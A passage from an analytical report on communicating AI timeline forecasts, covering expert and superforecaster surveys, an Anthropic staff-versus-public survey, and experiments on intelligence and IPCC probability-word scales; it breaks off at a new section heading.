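The Clay Institute's president was wrong despite having no AI to sell, while Hassabis was nearly right even though he had an obvious interest. However, OpenAI announced the solution first, about two months after Hassabis's window closed. One surprise doesn't discredit a 10% forecast, since such events should happen one time in ten. Some experts had also given low probabilities for a reason unrelated to AI. The prize rules require a wait of at least two years after publication, which those experts thought made the early dates almost impossible.

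Mathematicians gave governments a similar warning in June 2026. The Leiden Declaration, as Mind Matters quotes it, says that AI developers have "a strong commercial incentive" to overstate what their products can do. Leiden University (2026) reported more than 2,300 endorsements. The incentive is real, but five months later Claude had helped prove the most famous conjecture in the signatories' field. Mathematicians also have an interest, because AI threatens the standing of their profession. The declaration's supporters also want to protect human understanding of mathematics, and that aim doesn't depend on AI being bad at the subject.

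### What the expert panel's 2050 means

The Forecasting Research Institute asked the panel about AGI again in a survey from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The headline result, a median date of 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, came from a two-part question. The institute first asked for the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists. It then asked in which year this would happen, if it happened at all.

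AGI here meant an AI system on sale to customers that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks. It must also cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. A footnote to the same article instead describes the milestone as AI that beats the *top* human performance on the vast majority of such tasks, so even a careful reader could misunderstand which event was being forecast.

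The median expert gave an 80% chance that the panel would agree before 2100. The dates are conditional on that agreement, so readers who want the unconditional probability for a date have to multiply its stated probability by the chance of agreement.

| By | Chance, if the panel agrees before 2100 | Chance overall |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |

The last column is approximate, because the expert in the middle on one question may not be in the middle on the other. It suggests that the median expert's overall chance of AGI reaches 50% only in the late 2050s. "Experts expect AGI by 2050" makes the forecast sound earlier than it is, but "experts think AGI is decades away" leaves out a one-in-five chance that it arrives by 2039.

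The forecast is about what the panel will agree on, which the Institute once confused with what will happen. In its first survey, it described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress, then asked what percentage of panellists would pick each description as the best match at the end of 2030. It reported the answers as probabilities, including a 23% chance of rapid progress. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) objected that the share of panellists who pick a description is different from the probability that it comes true. Someone could be certain that progress will be moderate and still expect 23% of the panel to call it rapid. According to the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the Institute then revised its report. The AGI question avoids the mistake by asking for the probability that a majority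 will agree.

The panel's short-term forecasts give some reason to suspect that its dates are too late. In the spring survey, experts predicted that by the end of 2026 the best AI would complete 3.4-hour software tasks with 80% reliability. METR measured 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model while the survey was still open. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that benchmark results also outpaced most forecasters' near-term expectations in an earlier round. But these benchmarks are mostly coding tests, and an expert who underestimated AI at coding may still be right that the last few professions will take decades.

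*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) explains that superforecasters earn their title in forecasting tournaments. They underestimated AI more than the experts did in the period Todd scored, but in this survey they expected faster progress than the experts, so officials could no longer assume that superforecasters were the more cautious group. Their median date for AI that reliably completes eight-hour software tasks was 2028, compared with 2030 for the experts and 2037 for the public.

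### Anthropic's staff and the American public

Forecasts differ much more when the people asked work at an AI company. In August 2026 Anthropic asked 1,334 of its staff and 10,980 US adults mostly the same questions. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports that 91% of the staff and 39% of the adults expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030.

| | Forecasting Research Institute | Anthropic |
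|---|---|---|
| Date of survey | April–May 2026 | August 2026 |
| Event | Most of the panel agrees that AI beats top professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | AI is able to make a Nobel-level discovery |
| What people gave | A probability before 2100, then a year | Whether they expected it by 2030 |
| Result | 80% before 2100; if so, 2050 (experts) or 2047 (superforecasters) | 91% (staff), 39% (US adults) |

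The two surveys cover different achievements, so they don't show that Anthropic's staff expect the same progress 20 years sooner than the experts do. Making one brilliant discovery is a much lower bar than beating good lawyers, accountants and managers at nearly everything they do on a screen. The same person could expect the first by 2030 and the second in 2050 without contradiction.

The 91% is also a share of people, not a probability. If every staff member had given the discovery a 55% chance, all of them could have said they expected it. An aide who wrote that Anthropic's staff "give a 91% chance" of a Nobel-level discovery would repeat the Institute's old mistake in another form.

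The staff and the public can be compared on this question, with some care, since the 1,334 are only those who chose to answer. Their answers about their own jobs are harder to compare. *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), a Korean summary of the survey, reports that staff on average thought AI would be able to do 75% of their work by 2030, while US adults with jobs said 28%. But an electrician and a programmer could agree about everything AI will be able to do by 2030 and still give very different answers, because they do different work.

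Sacher and colleagues found that people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected more unemployment, and the link was similarly strong in both groups. The groups differed more in their experience of AI. Among US adults who use AI at work, 26% said it cuts the time for a task to a quarter or less, compared with 59% of the staff.

This makes it hard for an official to decide which experts to rely on. Anthropic's staff are worth listening to because they work with the technology every day and may see models before the public does. But they also work for a company that gains if people believe them, and the survey doesn't show how much of their forecast is knowledge and how much is hope. The difference between the groups is large enough to matter to a finance ministry. When the researchers put each group's answers into Anthropic's economic model, the median forecast for US economic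 growth in 2030 was 5.4% with the public's answers and 17.1% with the staff's.

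## Fixed scales of probability words in intelligence and climate reports

Ursula von der Leyen gave no probability when she told her audience what "we expect" from AI. American intelligence analysts who express a probability in words must choose from an official list that ties each expression to a range of percentages. British analysts and UN climate reports use their own lists. Governments have adopted these scales to prevent the kind of confusion that Sherman Kent uncovered in 1951, and several teams of psychologists have tested whether readers follow them.

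### Three official scales

The American scale comes from Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015), issued by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the country's intelligence agencies. Later amendments to the directive have not changed the scale. The British scale, called the Probability Yardstick, is in the UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025). The climate scale comes from *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010), and the IPCC kept the same ranges for its sixth report.

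| US intelligence | UK intelligence | IPCC |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance: 1–5% | Remote chance: above 0% to about 5% | Exceptionally unlikely: 0–1% |
| Very unlikely: 5–20% | Highly unlikely: about 10–20% | Very unlikely: 0–10% |
| Unlikely: 20–45% | Unlikely: about 25–35% | Unlikely: 0–33% |
| Roughly even chance: 45–55% | Realistic possibility: about 40% to just under 50% | About as likely as not: 33–66% |
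| Likely: 55–80% | Likely or probable: about 55–75% | Likely: 66–100% |
| Very likely: 80–95% | Highly likely: about 80–90% | Very likely: 90–100% |
| Almost certain: 95–99% | Almost certain: about 95% to just under 100% | Virtually certain: 99–100% |

"Likely" has a different range on each scale. An event with a 60% chance is "likely" to an American or British analyst but only "about as likely as not" to a climate scientist. The IPCC's ranges also overlap, so an event with a 97% chance is both "likely" and "very likely" in its reports. As Wintle and colleagues point out, readers may well assume that the range for "likely" stops where "very likely" begins.

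The British scale has gaps between its ranges. Most of them disappear if analysts round their estimates to the nearest five percentage points, but there is still no word for exactly 50%. This is awkward for AI timelines, which forecasters often summarize with a median date. A British analyst who agreed with Kokotajlo's "about 50% chance by end of 2028" would have no approved word for that probability.

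The hypothetical forecast from the first section, for AI that can do all remote work, shows how much the choice of scale matters.

| By the end of | Chance | US | UK | IPCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 8% | Very unlikely | Between two terms | Very unlikely |
| 2028 | 18% | Very unlikely | Highly unlikely | Unlikely |
| 2029 | 30% | Unlikely | Unlikely | Unlikely |
| 2030 | 41% | Unlikely | Realistic possibility | About as likely as not |
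| 2035 | 66% | Likely | Likely | Likely |
| 2050 | 86% | Very likely | Highly likely | Likely |

For the same 2030 probability, an American adviser would write "unlikely" and a British adviser "a realistic possibility". The American would also use a single term for both 2027 and 2028, although the probability more than doubles between those years. Lifland and colleagues gave a 35–65% chance that AI would be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. That range spans three American terms, from "unlikely" to "likely", but fits within one IPCC term.

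Britain has also changed its scale. In *Why don't they listen*, Omand (2010) showed an earlier version in which "realistic possibility" meant 25–50% and "unlikely" meant 15–20%. A 30% chance was a "realistic possibility" in 2010 but is "unlikely" today. An official who knew only the old scale would misread both terms.

### Why governments wanted rules

In October 2002 the US intelligence agencies stated as fact in an estimate, without a probability word, that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons. This was false. The analysts also judged with "moderate confidence" that Iraq had no nuclear weapon yet but was "likely" to have one by 2007 to 2009, so readers had to interpret a confidence level, a probability word and a range of dates together.

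The Senate intelligence committee concluded in 2004 that most of the estimate's main judgements either overstated the evidence or weren't supported by it. It also found that the analysts hadn't properly explained the uncertainties to policymakers. Later that year Congress passed an intelligence reform act. According to ODNI, the act requires someone to make sure that finished intelligence is objective and follows proper methods. ODNI issued its first analytic standards in 2007. American analysts already had a ranked list of probability words, but ODNI didn't add numbers to it until 2015.

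In 2004, an inquiry led by Lord Butler criticised the British government's use of intelligence on Iraq. In 2005, the government created the post of Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment. According to the Joint Intelligence Organisation, the holder now leads a profession of more than 1,700 analysts and is responsible for the probability yardstick.

A scale could not have corrected the evidence about Iraq, but an analyst who has to choose between "likely" and "almost certain" has to decide how sure to be. The UK government gives this as one purpose of the yardstick, which is meant to stop analysts from hinting at a judgement with sentences such as "if X were to occur then Y might happen". The same objection would apply to Kokotajlo's "it could happen any year now".

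The three groups that wrote the IPCC's 2007 report described uncertainty in different ways, and the group on reducing emissions didn't use probabilities at all. In 2010 an outside review found that some authors had expressed high confidence in statements that had little evidence behind them or were too vague to refute. The IPCC issued the new guidance a few months later.

### Likelihood and confidence

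All three organisations distinguish likelihood from confidence, but they have different rules for reporting the two.

Under the American directive, an analyst's confidence depends on the sources, the logic of the argument and how well the analyst understands the subject. A report can give both a likelihood and a confidence level, but never in the same sentence. According to the National Intelligence University, questions from senior policymakers had shown that they found sentences combining the two confusing. A reader who sees "we have high confidence that an attack is likely" could easily conclude that the attack is almost certain.

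Analysts can also give a confidence level but forget the likelihood. Saylor Academy's *Looking at the Fine Print* quotes an American estimate in which analysts judged "with high confidence" that Iran would not be able to produce enough plutonium for a weapon before about 2015. Taken literally, this means Iran had no chance of doing so, which is probably a stronger claim than they intended.

An AI forecast that followed the American rule would need two sentences: "AI will probably be able to do all remote work by the end of 2035. We have low confidence in this judgement because it depends on recent trends continuing."

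British analysts rate their confidence as high, moderate or low, based on the information they have, how rigorously they have analysed it, and how complex and changeable the subject is. They also explain briefly in writing where the remaining uncertainty comes from and, where possible, what would reduce it. Readers can tell from the rating how easily the judgement might change. Such a rating would have helped anyone who planned around the AI Futures Project's January 2026 medians, which Kokotajlo and Lifland moved in April and again in August.

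The IPCC first rates the evidence as limited, medium or robust and the agreement as low, medium or high, which gives nine combinations. It then uses both ratings to judge its confidence on a five-level scale from "very low" to "very high". Confidence generally rises with better evidence and closer agreement, but no formula connects them, and Mastrandrea and colleagues warn readers not to treat a confidence level as a probability.

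The IPCC's rules would be hard to apply to AI timelines. Under its guidance, authors should give the likelihood of an event only when their confidence is high or very high. Where evidence is limited and agreement is low, they should report only those two ratings. A panel on AI that followed the guidance might have to tell a minister "limited evidence, low agreement" and offer no probability. That would be honest, but the minister would still have to decide what to spend. The American and British intelligence rules suit the subject better because they let analysts give a probability and also say that they have little confidence in it.

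Forecasters could still borrow two practices from the IPCC. IPCC authors may not use "about as likely as not" to mean that they don't know, so readers can take the phrase as a considered estimate of about 50%. Mastrandrea and colleagues also suggest that each author write down an estimate before the group discusses it, since groups tend to converge on one view and become overconfident in it. Kent's board could have discovered its disagreement about Yugoslavia this way before it approved the text.

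### A table that few readers use

A scale only works if readers know it. *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel* (Budescu, Broomell and Por, 2009) reports a test of this with 223 people at the University of Illinois. Participants read 13 sentences taken or adapted from the IPCC's 2007 report, such as one saying that heat waves will "very likely" become more frequent. For each sentence, they gave their best, lowest and highest estimates of the probability that the IPCC's authors had in mind.

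One group saw only the sentences. Another saw the IPCC's table first and could reopen it at any time. The other two groups saw a numerical range beside the probability word in every sentence, either the IPCC's full range or a narrower one within it.

| Term | IPCC meaning in 2007 | Median estimate, no numbers in the sentence | Median estimate, numbers in the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | Above 90% | 86% | 90% |
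| Likely | Above 66% | 67% | 70% |
| Unlikely | Below 33% | 33% | 24% |
| Very unlikely | Below 10% | 33% | 17% |

The middle column combines the people who had no guide with those who had the table. Their median for "very unlikely" was more than three times the highest probability the IPCC allows for that term. A quarter of the participants took "very likely" to mean less than 70%. The table helped only a little. About 14% of the people who had it gave ranges fully within the IPCC's, compared with 6% of those who had no guide.

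Including numbers in the sentence reduced the share of best estimates outside the official range from 53% to 41%. The wording of the sentences may partly explain why the share was still so high. To get enough examples of "unlikely" and "very unlikely", the researchers rewrote four sentences, and three of these became double negatives. One said it was very unlikely that heat waves would *not* become more frequent. Anyone who missed the "not" would have given a high number, so the results may overstate how badly people read the negative terms.

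The IPCC amended its guidance partly in response to this experiment, according to Shaping Tomorrow's World's *Communicating about Uncertainty in Climate Change, Part I*. One small change to the scale was from "> 66%" to "66–100%". Wintle and colleagues cite work by Harris and others suggesting that this was an improvement, because readers stay closer to the intended meaning when they can see both ends of a range. But the IPCC still kept most of its numbers out of the sentences.

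Budescu and his colleagues then repeated the test in 24 countries and 17 languages, collecting almost 11,000 responses. *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) summarised the results for the panel. In every sample, people took the words to mean something closer to 50% than the IPCC authors intended. When the range appeared beside the word, their estimates matched the scale more often, and they distinguished the terms more clearly. Speakers of different languages also agreed more closely on what each term meant, which matters for any international body that reports on AI.

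IPCC authors disagreed about whether to act on this. Verma, Howgego and Padma quote Shreekant Gupta, who said the panel "would do well to consider the study carefully". N. H. Ravindranath saw no reason for change because policymakers from 195 countries had understood the current descriptions and none had raised a serious objection. The lack of objections is weak evidence that they had understood, because people who misread a familiar word don't usually notice. The members of Kent's board, for example, hadn't objected to "serious possibility".

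### Numbers beside the word

Wintle and colleagues ran a similar test of the American scale, which has the advantage of ranges that don't overlap. Their 924 participants, members of the public mostly from Australia, read eight sentences from US intelligence reports. One group had no guide, and a second had a link to the full table. A third could see the range in a pop-up by moving the mouse over the word, and a fourth saw it in brackets in the sentence, as in "very unlikely (05–20%)".

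The researchers measured how far each participant's range overlapped with the official one. For example, if someone took "very unlikely" to mean 1–15%, that range and the official 5–20% share 10 of the 19 points they span together, an overlap of 53%. The 32% reported earlier for readers without guidance is an average of such overlaps.

This method penalises readers who interpret a word more narrowly than the official range. Someone who takes "likely" to mean 60–75% has understood the American scale but scores only 60%. Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *On measuring agreement with numerically bounded linguistic probability schemes*, therefore reanalysed the same data, counting only how much of each participant's range fell inside the official one.

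| What readers had | Overlap, Wintle and colleagues | Overlap, Mandel and Irwin | Best estimates inside the official range |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guide | 32% | 51% | 59% |
| Link to the table | 39% | 60% | 64% |
| Pop-up over the word | 40% | 60% | 65% |
| Range in brackets | 66% | 82% | 82% |

Readers score much better on the fairer measure, but the brackets do best on all three measures. The table did poorly mainly because people ignored it. Only 47% of those who had the link clicked on it, and those who did used it for an average of two sentences out of eight. In one of Budescu's online surveys, participants opened the table about one time in eight. These people were in a study about what the words meant, so a busy official is unlikely to check the table more often.

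Even readers who consult the table do worse than those who see the numbers in the text. In *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities*, Mandel and Irwin (2021) first showed 1,202 people in Canada and the United States NATO's list of probability words. Some saw the list with its numbers, where "likely" means 60–90% and "unlikely" means 10–40%, and others saw it without them. All then read a forecast about 1,000 civilians in a humanitarian crisis. It said it was likely, or unlikely, that half of them would survive, or die, and gave the probability in words, numbers or both, depending on the group.

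Among people who saw only words, the median estimates for "likely" and "unlikely" were both close to 50%. Those who looked at the list again just before answering did better, but not as well as people whose forecast included numbers. About a tenth of the words-only group answered within a percentage point of 50% and gave almost no range around it. Hardly anyone in the other groups did this. Mandel and Irwin suspect that some people can't turn a probability word into a number at all. The forecast may also have prompted answers of 50% by referring to half the civilians.

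The people who saw only numbers did as well as those who saw words and numbers together, so the word isn't strictly necessary. Budescu argues for printing both because some readers prefer words and others prefer numbers. But the word can do some harm. An American report that called a 41% chance of an AI milestone "unlikely (20–45%)" would give readers the right range while drawing their attention to the milestone not happening.

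The order of the word and the number may matter too. *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments*, from the European Food Safety Authority, describes an experiment by Jenkins and colleagues with the formats "unlikely", "20% chance", "unlikely [20% chance]" and "20% chance [unlikely]". When the word came first, people tended to match the phrase with outcomes at the far end of the range or beyond it, including ones that never occurred, but they didn't do this when the number came first. Jenkins and colleagues concluded that readers give most weight to whatever comes first. Participants chose outcomes rather than estimating probabilities, so the experiment doesn't show that Wintle's brackets would have worked better the other way round, though writing "20% chance (unlikely)" takes no extra space.

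Numbers also seem less likely than words to change in retelling. Salmen, Dhami and Fiedler (2021) used messages from official documents on politics, the environment, health and the economy, and concluded that numbers are more likely than words to convey such messages accurately and without bias. This fits what happened to Christiano's forecasts in November, when Mowshowitz's summary left out the three-year window and changed the event but kept the 50%.

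### Choosing how wide the range should be

Even when a report prints the scale's standard range after each probability word, readers can't tell where in that range an estimate falls. On the American scale, 56% and 79% are both "likely (55–80%)", although they could lead to different decisions. Budescu would let writers give a narrower range, such as "likely (65–75%)", when they have good enough evidence.

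The Illinois experiment suggests that readers would notice a narrower range. People who saw a five-point range beside "very likely" gave ranges of their own that were 11 points wide, while those who saw the IPCC's full range gave ranges 23 points wide. The first group's ranges were also more likely to fall within the official limits. A forecaster whose evidence supports nothing narrower than 35–65% could show this by printing that range beside the word.

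A wide band also makes it easier to oversell a forecast. In *Numbers Tell, Words Sell*, Thaler, Toma and Wang (2024) found that people choose words over numbers when they want to persuade. In one of their two experiments, academic researchers described the results of economics papers to government policymakers. An advocate who thinks an AI milestone has a 57% chance can truthfully call it "probable" under the American rules and hope that the listener hears 75%. Including a range of 55–60% in the sentence would prevent that.

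Many organisations resist printing numbers because they worry about looking more precise than they are, which is the UK government's stated reason for using words. Wintle and colleagues describe a Canadian intelligence unit that put figures beside its probability words between 2004 and 2011, as in "very unlikely (1/10)". Its members disliked the idea at first, but Alan Barnes, who ran the trial, reported that they got used to it and that the figures made them pay more attention to their judgements.

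### Scales built from readers' own usage

An agency could adopt the meanings readers already give to probability words instead of teaching them an official scale. Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2015), in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, built such scales from surveys. They asked more than 300 Americans what four of the IPCC's terms meant, and drew the boundary between neighbouring terms at the point where both fitted equally well. They then checked the result against how people in Britain and Australia had read the IPCC's sentences.

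| Term | IPCC | Scale built from usage |
|---|---|---|
| Very likely | Above 90% | 75–100% |
| Likely | Above 66% | 40–75% |
| Unlikely | Below 33% | 15–40% |
| Very unlikely | Below 10% | 0–15% |

In Britain, 50% of readers' best estimates fell within the new ranges, compared with 27% within the IPCC's. In Australia, the figures were 45% and 25%. The new ranges matched more estimates even though readers could look at the IPCC's table, which favoured the official scale.

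Some of the improvement occurs only because wider ranges include more answers. The new range for "very likely" is 25 points wide instead of 10. That doesn't explain the result for "likely", whose range moved down but stayed about the same width. But the lower range has a serious drawback, because a forecaster could call an event "likely" when it had only a 42% chance, which could mislead a minister deciding whether to prepare for it.

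Ho and colleagues also tried the method on intelligence analysts, building a scale from the answers of 34 Canadians and testing it on 27 British analysts. The British analysts' judgements matched the new scale 79% of the time, compared with 53% for the American scale and 56% for the British scale then in use. For most expressions, their readings were closer to the American scale than to the British one. The samples were tiny, but the mismatch is a concern because British analysts were expected to use the British scale in their reports.

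Britain has since replaced that scale. The government says it drew on academic research to choose new terms and ranges as close as possible to an average reader's understanding. In the United States, Wintle and colleagues found that the public's understanding of the terms already matched the official scale fairly well. Their participants gave "likely" a best estimate of about 75%, inside the official range. But they read the most extreme terms, "almost certain" and "almost no chance", as less extreme than intended.

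A probability scale based entirely on ordinary usage would therefore work less well at its extremes, where many of the most important AI forecasts belong. A government needs to distinguish a 1% chance of catastrophe from a 10% chance. If ordinary readers take "very unlikely" to cover both, the scale will merge them. Wintle and colleagues suggest reserving certain words for the extremes, but printing the percentage is simpler.

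### Words for time and for the event

Even a perfect scale would define only the probability. Under the American directive, analysts must be clear about "the likelihood, timing, and nature" of an outcome, but the directive lists words only for likelihood. An analyst who writes that AGI is "likely (55–80%)" to arrive "soon" has followed the scale exactly, yet two readers who both take this to mean a 70% chance could differ by twenty years on the date.

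Budescu and colleagues noticed a similar problem with how the IPCC described events. For example, it wrote that a major system of ocean currents was "very unlikely" to go through a "large abrupt transition" this century. Readers who agreed on the probability could still differ over how large and abrupt the change had to be. In the experiment, people also gave "likely" a higher number in a sentence about "the most extreme" hot and cold nights than in one about a sea level rise of four metres or more. Budescu and colleagues thought this might be because the first event was vaguer, though the sentences also differed in other ways. They advised authors to define events as precisely as possible and to give probabilities mainly for unambiguous events.

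AI forecasts need this advice more than climate reports do. Scientists can measure sea level, but there is no agreed way to measure whether AI is "transformative". The IPCC's reviewers also found in 2010 that it is easier to be sure about a vague event. A forecaster who called it "almost certain (95–99%)" that AI will transform the economy by 2040 would be hard to prove wrong, because even a modest change in office work could count.

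## Standard ways to state an AI timeline

A standard form for AI timelines would have to specify the event and the date as well as the probability. The argument for adopting one is that readers give the same words different meanings without noticing, that some of these differences are large enough to change what a government does, and that a standard form would reduce them with little enough effort to be worthwhile. The evidence is much better for some of these claims than for others.

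### Misunderstandings that nobody notices

Surveys since 1964 leave little doubt that people put different numbers on the same probability word. There is less evidence on how people read the other words in an AI forecast. Psychologists have tested how people read "in the next ten years", but apparently nobody has tested how officials read "soon" or "short timelines" in a forecast about AI.

The claim that readers don't notice rests mostly on stories, such as Kent's about his board. In another, the Joint Chiefs of Staff gave the 1961 plan to overthrow Castro a "fair chance" of success. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) reports that the Chiefs privately put the chance at about 30%. Brigadier General David Gray, who wrote the Chiefs' report, assumed people would take "fair" to mean "not too good". President Kennedy thought it meant the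 odds were favourable, and he approved what became the Bay of Pigs invasion.

People remember such stories because something went wrong, so they don't show how often readers misunderstand without noticing. Such misunderstandings are probably not rare. "Fair" is an ordinary word, and Kennedy had no reason to ask what it meant. Most people in the experiments on official scales didn't look up the words either, even when the table was one click away.

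### Differences that change a decision

Some misreadings do no harm because they don't change the decision. Suppose an emergency AI unit would cost £100 million and would prevent £500 million of damage if a certain kind of AI arrived before 2030, but would otherwise be useless. The unit is worth funding if the chance of arrival is above 20% (100 ÷ 500). If a forecaster calls the arrival "a real possibility", a minister who reads this as 10% should reject the unit, and one who reads it as 40% should fund it. But if the unit would prevent £10 billion of damage, it is worth funding at any chance above 1%, so both ministers should fund it.

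A standard matters most for expensive measures whose benefits are large but not overwhelming. Cheap precautions against a catastrophe are worth taking on almost any reading of "could", so a standard matters less for them.

Officials also need to know how likely each option is to work, not only which one is most likely to succeed. In 2009 General Stanley McChrystal recommended sending 40,000 more soldiers to Afghanistan because this offered "the best prospect for success". *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017) points out that the best available chance may still be too small to make an option worthwhile. The same is true of an AI bill that offers "our best chance of being ready in time".

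Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser also tested whether probabilities affect what officials decide. They gave three fictional decisions to 208 students at the National War College, most of them senior American military officers. One decision was whether to send special forces to rescue three hostages in Syria. Some officials read that there was an 80% chance the hostages were in the suspected building, while others read 65% or 50%. The researchers varied the estimates in the other two decisions in a similar way. The officials generally supported the plans when the estimates were optimistic and opposed them when the estimates were pessimistic, so a misreading of 15 or 30 points could plausibly change an official's mind.

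### How officials decide when they see numbers

Many people in government worry that putting a number on a guess makes it look like a measurement and encourages leaders to act on weak evidence. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser tested this by giving some participants probabilities in words and others in percentages. They also gave one version of the hostage decision to 199 students at Air University, another military college.

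| Hostage decision, Air University students | Words | Percentages |
|---|---|---|
| Support for the rescue, out of 7 | 5.3 | 4.5 |
| Support for waiting for more information, out of 7 | 3.1 | 4.1 |

The percentages made these officials more cautious, whereas critics had feared that numbers would encourage action. Among the War College students, who considered all three decisions, average support was only 0.1 points lower with percentages, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In a sample of 1,458 members of the public, people were also less willing to act when they saw percentages.

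Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser left open whether the percentages made people think harder or simply put them off. Part of the effect may have a simpler explanation, which is that the percentages described worse odds than people usually take the words to mean. The researchers turned "likely" into 65% and "very likely" into 80%, but Mosteller and Youtz found that people take these phrases to mean about 69% and 85%. In the hostage decision, it was "likely" that the hostages were in the building and "very likely" that soldiers could bring them out alive if they were. Someone who read the words in the usual way would put the chance of a rescue at 59% (0.69 × 0.85), while someone who saw the percentages would get 52% (0.65 × 0.80). The gap was wider for the risk of harming civilians, which the worded version called "unlikely", usually taken to mean about 16%, and the percentage version put at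 35%.

The raid may therefore have looked safer in words than in numbers, and officers may have approved it because they thought the odds were better than the analysts meant. If so, the experiment gives officials another reason to ask for numbers, though it doesn't show that numbers make people cautious in general.

More caution isn't always better. An official who hears that there is a 35% chance of AI automating all white-collar work before 2028 might commission another study that isn't finished until 2028, when the automation may have already happened.

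### What a forecast loses when words replace numbers

The 2018 study by Friedman and colleagues measured how much accuracy forecasts lose when words replace numbers. The data came from a forecasting tournament held from 2011 to 2015, in which 1,832 people made 888,328 forecasts on 380 questions about world politics, such as whether North Korea would set off a nuclear bomb before a certain date.

The researchers scored each forecast by its squared error. If someone gives a 60% chance to an event that happens, the score is 0.16 (0.4²). They then replaced each forecast with the midpoint of the range that a word would cover and scored it again. For example, "we judge that it will happen" means only that the chance is above 50%, so a forecast of 98% became 75%.

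| Kind of wording | Number of ranges | Increase in average error, all forecasters | Increase in average error, superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| The official US scale | 7 | 0.7% | 6% |
| "High", "moderate" or "low" confidence | 3 | 12% | 236% |
| "We assess", "we judge" | 2 | 31% | 562% |

Most forecasters lose little accuracy by using the official US scale, so that loss alone would be a poor reason to abandon it. They lose much more with phrases such as "we expect", from which a reader learns only that the speaker thinks an event is more likely than not. Many public statements about AI timelines use phrases like this.

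The average increases in error for superforecasters look very large partly because their errors were small to begin with. A forecaster who gives 98% to an event that happens has an error of 0.0004 (0.02²), and changing the forecast to 75% raises it to 0.0625 (0.25²). A few questions with large increases also raise the average. On the median question, the superforecasters' errors rose by 2% with the US scale and by 142% with two ranges. Still, vague language loses the most information when the forecaster is good.

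The table gives the losses for a reader who knows the exact range for each word and takes the middle of it. Real readers do neither, so a forecast in words probably loses more than that.

The study's implications for AI are less clear. On average, people made the forecasts 76 days before the question closed. Friedman and colleagues found similar results for the shorter and longer forecasts in their data, but they acknowledge that they can't tell from the data whether precision helps over several years. A forecaster who can tell a 60% chance from a 70% chance of an election result next month may not be able to do the same for an AI development in 2035.

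### People who are new to giving numbers

People without practice can be bad at expressing probabilities as numbers. In the second experiment by Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, the War College students answered 35 questions, such as whether Russia's economy had grown in 2014. Those who answered with percentages made errors that were 14% larger on average than those who chose from seven phrases.

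The main cause was overconfidence. People who could choose any number often chose one near 0% or 100%, while the phrases kept them away from the extremes. The size of the gap depends on the method used to convert the phrases into numbers for scoring, and it fell to 6% and 8% with two other methods. The gap was not statistically significant among the better half of the officials.

Overconfidence is common among the officials who would use a standard. Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain than You Think*, analysed more than 60,000 judgements by about 2,000 national security officials from over forty NATO allies and partners. He found the officials "overwhelmingly overconfident", but two minutes of training significantly improved their performance.

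An aide therefore shouldn't translate a witness's "likely" into a percentage and report it as the witness's view. It is safer to ask the witness for a number, since the witness has at least thought about the question and may have practice at giving numerical forecasts. Lifland, for example, has published numerical AI forecasts for years.

### Who prefers words, and whom people trust

Speakers may resist a standard even if their listeners would like one. People tend to prefer words when they give a probability and numbers when they receive one. *Verbal versus numerical probabilities* (Erev and Cohen, 1990) called this the preference paradox. Mandel and Irwin cite two other studies with the same result, and a study of the US National Weather Service's tweets, in which 99.9% of the probability forecasts used words.

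The paradox may not hold everywhere. Juanchich and Sirota (2020), in *Do people really prefer verbal probabilities*, concluded that earlier research had used varied methods and given no clear answer. Where it does hold, listeners can't expect speakers to volunteer numbers.

Speakers may also fear that admitting uncertainty will make people trust them less. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports four experiments and a trial on the BBC News website that tested whether it does. Participants read short news texts about subjects such as immigration. Putting a numerical range around a figure reduced trust only slightly, while saying in words that the figure was uncertain reduced it more. People's existing opinions affected how much they trusted the facts, but not how they reacted to the uncertainty.

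*The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) found much the same in a survey of 10,519 people about COVID-19 figures. Giving a range made the number seem slightly less trustworthy but did not affect trust in the source. Both studies were about existing facts, such as how many people had a disease. Readers may be more forgiving of uncertainty about the future, because they don't expect a forecaster to know it.

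*Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers* (Collins and Mandel, 2019) found that when forecasters gave a low probability to an event that then happened, those who had used numbers kept more credibility than those who had used words. When the event didn't happen, those who had used words looked more credible. For high probabilities, the format made no difference. So if AGI arrives next year, someone who gave it a 20% chance may keep more credibility than someone who called it "unlikely".

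Collins and Mandel also found that words convey an implied recommendation more clearly than numbers do. This helps a campaigner who wants to tell a minister what to do, but it is a drawback for a civil servant who is supposed to report the forecast and leave the decision to someone else.

### The forms people use for AI

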